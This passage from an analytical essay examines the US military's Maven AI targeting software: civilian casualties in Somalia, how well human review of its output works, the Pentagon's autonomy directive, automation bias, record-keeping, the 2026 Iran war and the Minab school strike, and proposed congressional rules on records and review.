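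The underlying reports vary in quality too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an older summary, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents Airwars considered reasonably well supported. The two periods in the comparison already total 104 deaths, so the comparison probably includes weaker allegations. US forces had confirmed five deaths.

US policy changed just before Maven arrived. Early in his first term, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, Bot Mutiny explains, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, Amnesty International counted at least 35 air strikes in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The newspaper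 attributed the escalation to Trump's directive. Nearly all the 2017 strikes must have come before Maven.

It is also unclear how much operators used the software. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms. Manson told NPR that early models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, and that operators got angry at such errors and stopped using the tools. The algorithms cannot have caused many deaths while nobody was using them, although later versions may have had more influence.

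Changes in policy therefore explain most of the rise better than Maven does. Maven may still have contributed, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. Shabibi does not claim to have proved that it caused the deaths, and the article says that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible". The article claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The Somali figures support that claim, but they do not support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

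### Cases in which detection helped

The evidence that Maven has protected people is mostly anecdotal. In the interview that Texas Public Radio republished, Manson told NPR that AI once detected a farmer crossing a field that US forces were about to strike, and that they called off the attack in time. The farmer appears to be the shepherd in *Point, click, destroy*, since humans took about 40 seconds to notice the man in both versions. But in *Point, click, destroy*, the Maven team ran its software on the video only afterwards. If so, the software did not save him, though it might have given the crew about 39 more seconds to stop the strike had it been running.

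In Manson's other example, algorithms located US Marines during a fight quickly enough for their side to confirm that they were safe before calling in a missile on the enemy. This benefited American troops, but commanders have other ways of locating their own troops that they don't have for civilians. There appears to be no public count of strikes that US forces cancelled because an algorithm had detected a civilian.

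## Did humans stay in control of the targeting?

CENTCOM says that people made the decisions in the February 2024 strikes. No public evidence contradicts this, and it is probably true in the sense that no software launched a weapon on its own. It is harder to tell how carefully people checked the software's output, and how much the software had already shaped the options they considered.

### The military's assurances

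Moore told Bloomberg in February 2024 that no algorithm reached a conclusion and passed it to the next step by itself. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she said. She added that US operators took the risk of mistakes seriously and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

CENTCOM can ensure that a person checks each step by ordering it. Whether errors are noticed depends on how well the checks work, and the checkers' impressions are poor evidence of that. They remember the errors they caught, which were mostly obvious, and do not know about the ones they missed.

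By September 2024 Moore was using "point of interest" for what staff had before they vetted a target. The term usefully separates such objects from approved targets, but Kraus recounts that the 18th Airborne Corps also used it for the locations it sent to Ukraine in 2022, to avoid implying that the United States was directly fighting Russia. The Corps often sent an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location, so a "point of interest" could differ little from a target.

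### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that applied to the 2024 strikes, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Officials often speak as if Pentagon policy always required a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites Mike Murray, a four-star general who suggested this in 2021. Neither the earlier directive nor the 2023 version contains such a rule. The policy allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, although senior officials must first approve most of them. The word "appropriate" in the policy has also lacked a clear definition, according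 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

It is doubtful that the directive covers Maven. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not fire anything. CSET calls the Maven Smart System a decision-support system, though it also lists the directive first among the policies that guide the military's responsible use of AI. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", which fairly describes what Maven does.

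The answer depends on whether Maven is part of a weapon system or just supplies information to people who have one. Maven looks like a source of information when an analyst's confirmed detection passes through several offices before reaching a bomber crew, and more like part of a weapon when a user can select a detection, choose an aircraft and order the strike on one screen. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who expanded the support to Ukraine as commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". His view as a commander of what the software does does not change its status under the directive.

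If the Pentagon classified Maven as a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous as long as people chose the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The Pentagon would still have to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, make its data sources auditable and certify that its operators had been trained. These requirements would be useful because CENTCOM has published no accuracy figures for its models.

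Moore's assurance therefore went beyond what the directive required. A human check at every step was CENTCOM's practice, which it could presumably relax without violating the directive.

### Automation bias

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that AI-assisted targeting carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. She also argued that commanders who hand work to machines lose the skill of doing it themselves. Elke Schwarz of the London School of Economics told the newspaper that people tend not to question a computer's decisions.

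In Manson's 2026 book, an officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, the officer was an Army artillery targeter who had been sceptical at first and had little insight into why the machine had flagged each object.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he seems to have been confirming detections, a step that comes before a target is vetted and approved. A careful officer would also click "accept" again and again if nearly all of the boxes were right. Nobody has published how many wrong detections he was shown or how many of those he rejected, and both numbers are needed to judge his checking.

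An officer who cannot see why the software flagged a picture can still confirm that it shows a tank, because the evidence is in the picture. It is much harder to check a suggestion that software has assembled from many sources, such as intercepted signals, old reports and satellite images. As far as Moore described it, CENTCOM's use of computer vision in 2024 mostly required the easier kind of check.

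The early users in Somalia who disconnected Maven's error-prone algorithms show that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine. Automation bias is probably a bigger danger once a tool is good. An analyst who finds a mistake in every third box will keep looking for them, but may stop after 500 boxes without one. Better software could therefore make fewer errors while the person checking misses more of them.

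### Time to check

Manson's Bloomberg feature of February 2024 included an estimate that a targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. In August 2024, CSET reported that Army leaders hoped units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. The 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people.

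| Pace | People | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 targets an hour, without Maven | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 80 targets an hour, with Maven | 1 | 45 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (the Army's goal) | 20 | 72 seconds |

The 1,000 figure was a goal in 2024, not a measured result. The 72-second figure is also correct only if all 20 people do nothing but make decisions and only one person looks at each case. If two people had to check every decision, each would have 36 seconds.

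Time per decision does not by itself show how good a check is. Forty-five seconds is plenty of time to see that a box contains a tank, but far too little to find out who uses a warehouse. An officer may also get through more targets because the software handles the clerical work. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, who ran Maven in its early years, said that before such tools people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

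CSET found that the corps's targeting cell of 20 could match the performance of a celebrated American cell from the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. If those 2,000 spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Cukor's ratio implies, that was equivalent to 60 people doing it full time, three times the size of the new cell. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about the Iraq war cell, and some of the old analysis may have been redundant. Even so, the comparison suggests that the new way of working saves some thinking time as well as clerical time.

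CSIS argues that the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigour, because users can validate the labels that AI has applied. This shows that checking is possible, but not that people do it well under pressure.

The objection that speed undermined human control is fairly weak for the strikes of 2 February 2024, because the military had five days between the attack in Jordan and its response. Even one team working around the clock on one target at a time would have had about 85 minutes for each of the 85 targets, and planners had probably studied many of the sites for longer. The objection is stronger for targets that appeared at the last moment and for launchers in Yemen that were ready to fire.

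### What people get to look at

Even an analyst with plenty of time can check only what appears on the screen. According to Manson's book, troops in the 2019 raid near Barisha attacked a van that human observers had missed until the software detected it, though people made the decision to fire.

Supporters of Maven can reply that someone or something has to choose what analysts look at. CSIS notes that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Before Maven, analysts' priorities, habits and luck determined which small part of the imagery they saw. Software can cover far more of it. Kraus recounts a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

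Targeting software searches for what its developers trained it to find. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the military trains its targeting systems mainly to detect threats. It says that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for algorithms to recognise aid workers, and that protective emblems such as the red cross appear to be missing from the training data or treated as background. An analyst might therefore see a box around every truck in a street but none around a clinic there.

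People can still notice a clinic, and the Maven Smart System can outline protected buildings that someone has already mapped. But some control over targeting has moved to whoever decides what the model should learn to detect. If developers train the model to find rocket launchers but not ambulances, they influence later strikes without taking part in them.

### Responsibility without records

The commander who approves a strike is responsible for it, whatever software the staff used. But if there is no record of what the software contributed, an investigator cannot tell whether the commander trusted a bad detection or ignored a good one, and the military cannot correct the fault.

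CENTCOM said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was one of those Moore had described. This worried Dorsey, who told The Independent it implied that the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM's answer does not quite establish that, because the data may exist in a system that neither the investigators nor the press office consulted.

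Such software could make strikes easier to investigate. Manson told Hendrix that, according to people she spoke to, every piece of data in these systems carries a tag and reviewers can trace it. This is plausible, since the Maven Smart System replaced spreadsheets, emails and phone calls that were difficult to reconstruct afterwards. The tags help only if the military keeps them and its investigators ask for them. CENTCOM's answer is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI, which are reprinted in the directive and call for "transparent and auditable" methods and data sources in its AI capabilities generally, not only in weapons.

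Without records, people can freely blame or credit the software. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had been loading water containers into his car. Just Security suggests that an algorithm trained to spot car bombs may have nominated the car. A member of the Maven team claimed that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Kraus reports that Maven played no part in the strike. If so, Maven's algorithms did not nominate the car, and the team member was guessing what the software would have detected.

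### Maven in the Iran war

Maven has grown much larger since Moore's interview. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, directed that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS estimates it has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

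The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested human control of targeting on a much larger scale. US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people shared the work and had presumably prepared much of the target list in advance. Manson cautioned in her interview with Hendrix that the total was not necessarily due to AI. She told GZERO Media that the system's capacity had risen from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with the addition of language models, and that the ability to verify its output was quietly eroding.

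The software was also doing more than Moore had described. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use. In 2024 Moore had said people were better than software at this sort of work, so her assurances are weak evidence of how much control people had in 2026.

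### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Some other counts are higher. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

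Press accounts mostly agree that old information was a central problem. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports a preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information properly. Better-connected software might have prevented that failure.

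Accounts differ in how much they blame Maven. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System recommended it for attack. As EconoTimes relays their account, some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. These accounts are compatible, because people may have failed to update the record, the software may have recommended the school based on that record, and other people may then have approved the recommendations too readily.

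David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human decision is not much protection if it relies on wrong information. Semafor notes that people who had only old information and did not compare satellite images from different dates would hardly have questioned the target. Staff could have checked every step, as Moore said they did in 2024, and still approved the strike if each check relied on the same old record.

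The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. In July, lawmakers demanded that it release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, so Maven's part in the strike has not been established.

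### Proposed rules on records and review

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the most relevant proposal on 10 June 2026, as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the proposal would require the systems it covers to allow human supervision and intervention and to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Its operational testing office would check that the systems worked in realistic conditions, although that year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

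Good records would let investigators see what the software recommended, and perhaps how long a person spent reviewing it. They would make it possible to measure automation bias, though not prevent it. It is unclear whether the proposed duties would apply to decision-support systems such as Maven. Just Security recommends closing that gap by explicitly requiring the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved in any incident of civilian harm, even if they only supported a human decision.

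None of this was law by early December. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still deciding what to put in the bill on 3 December, in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.
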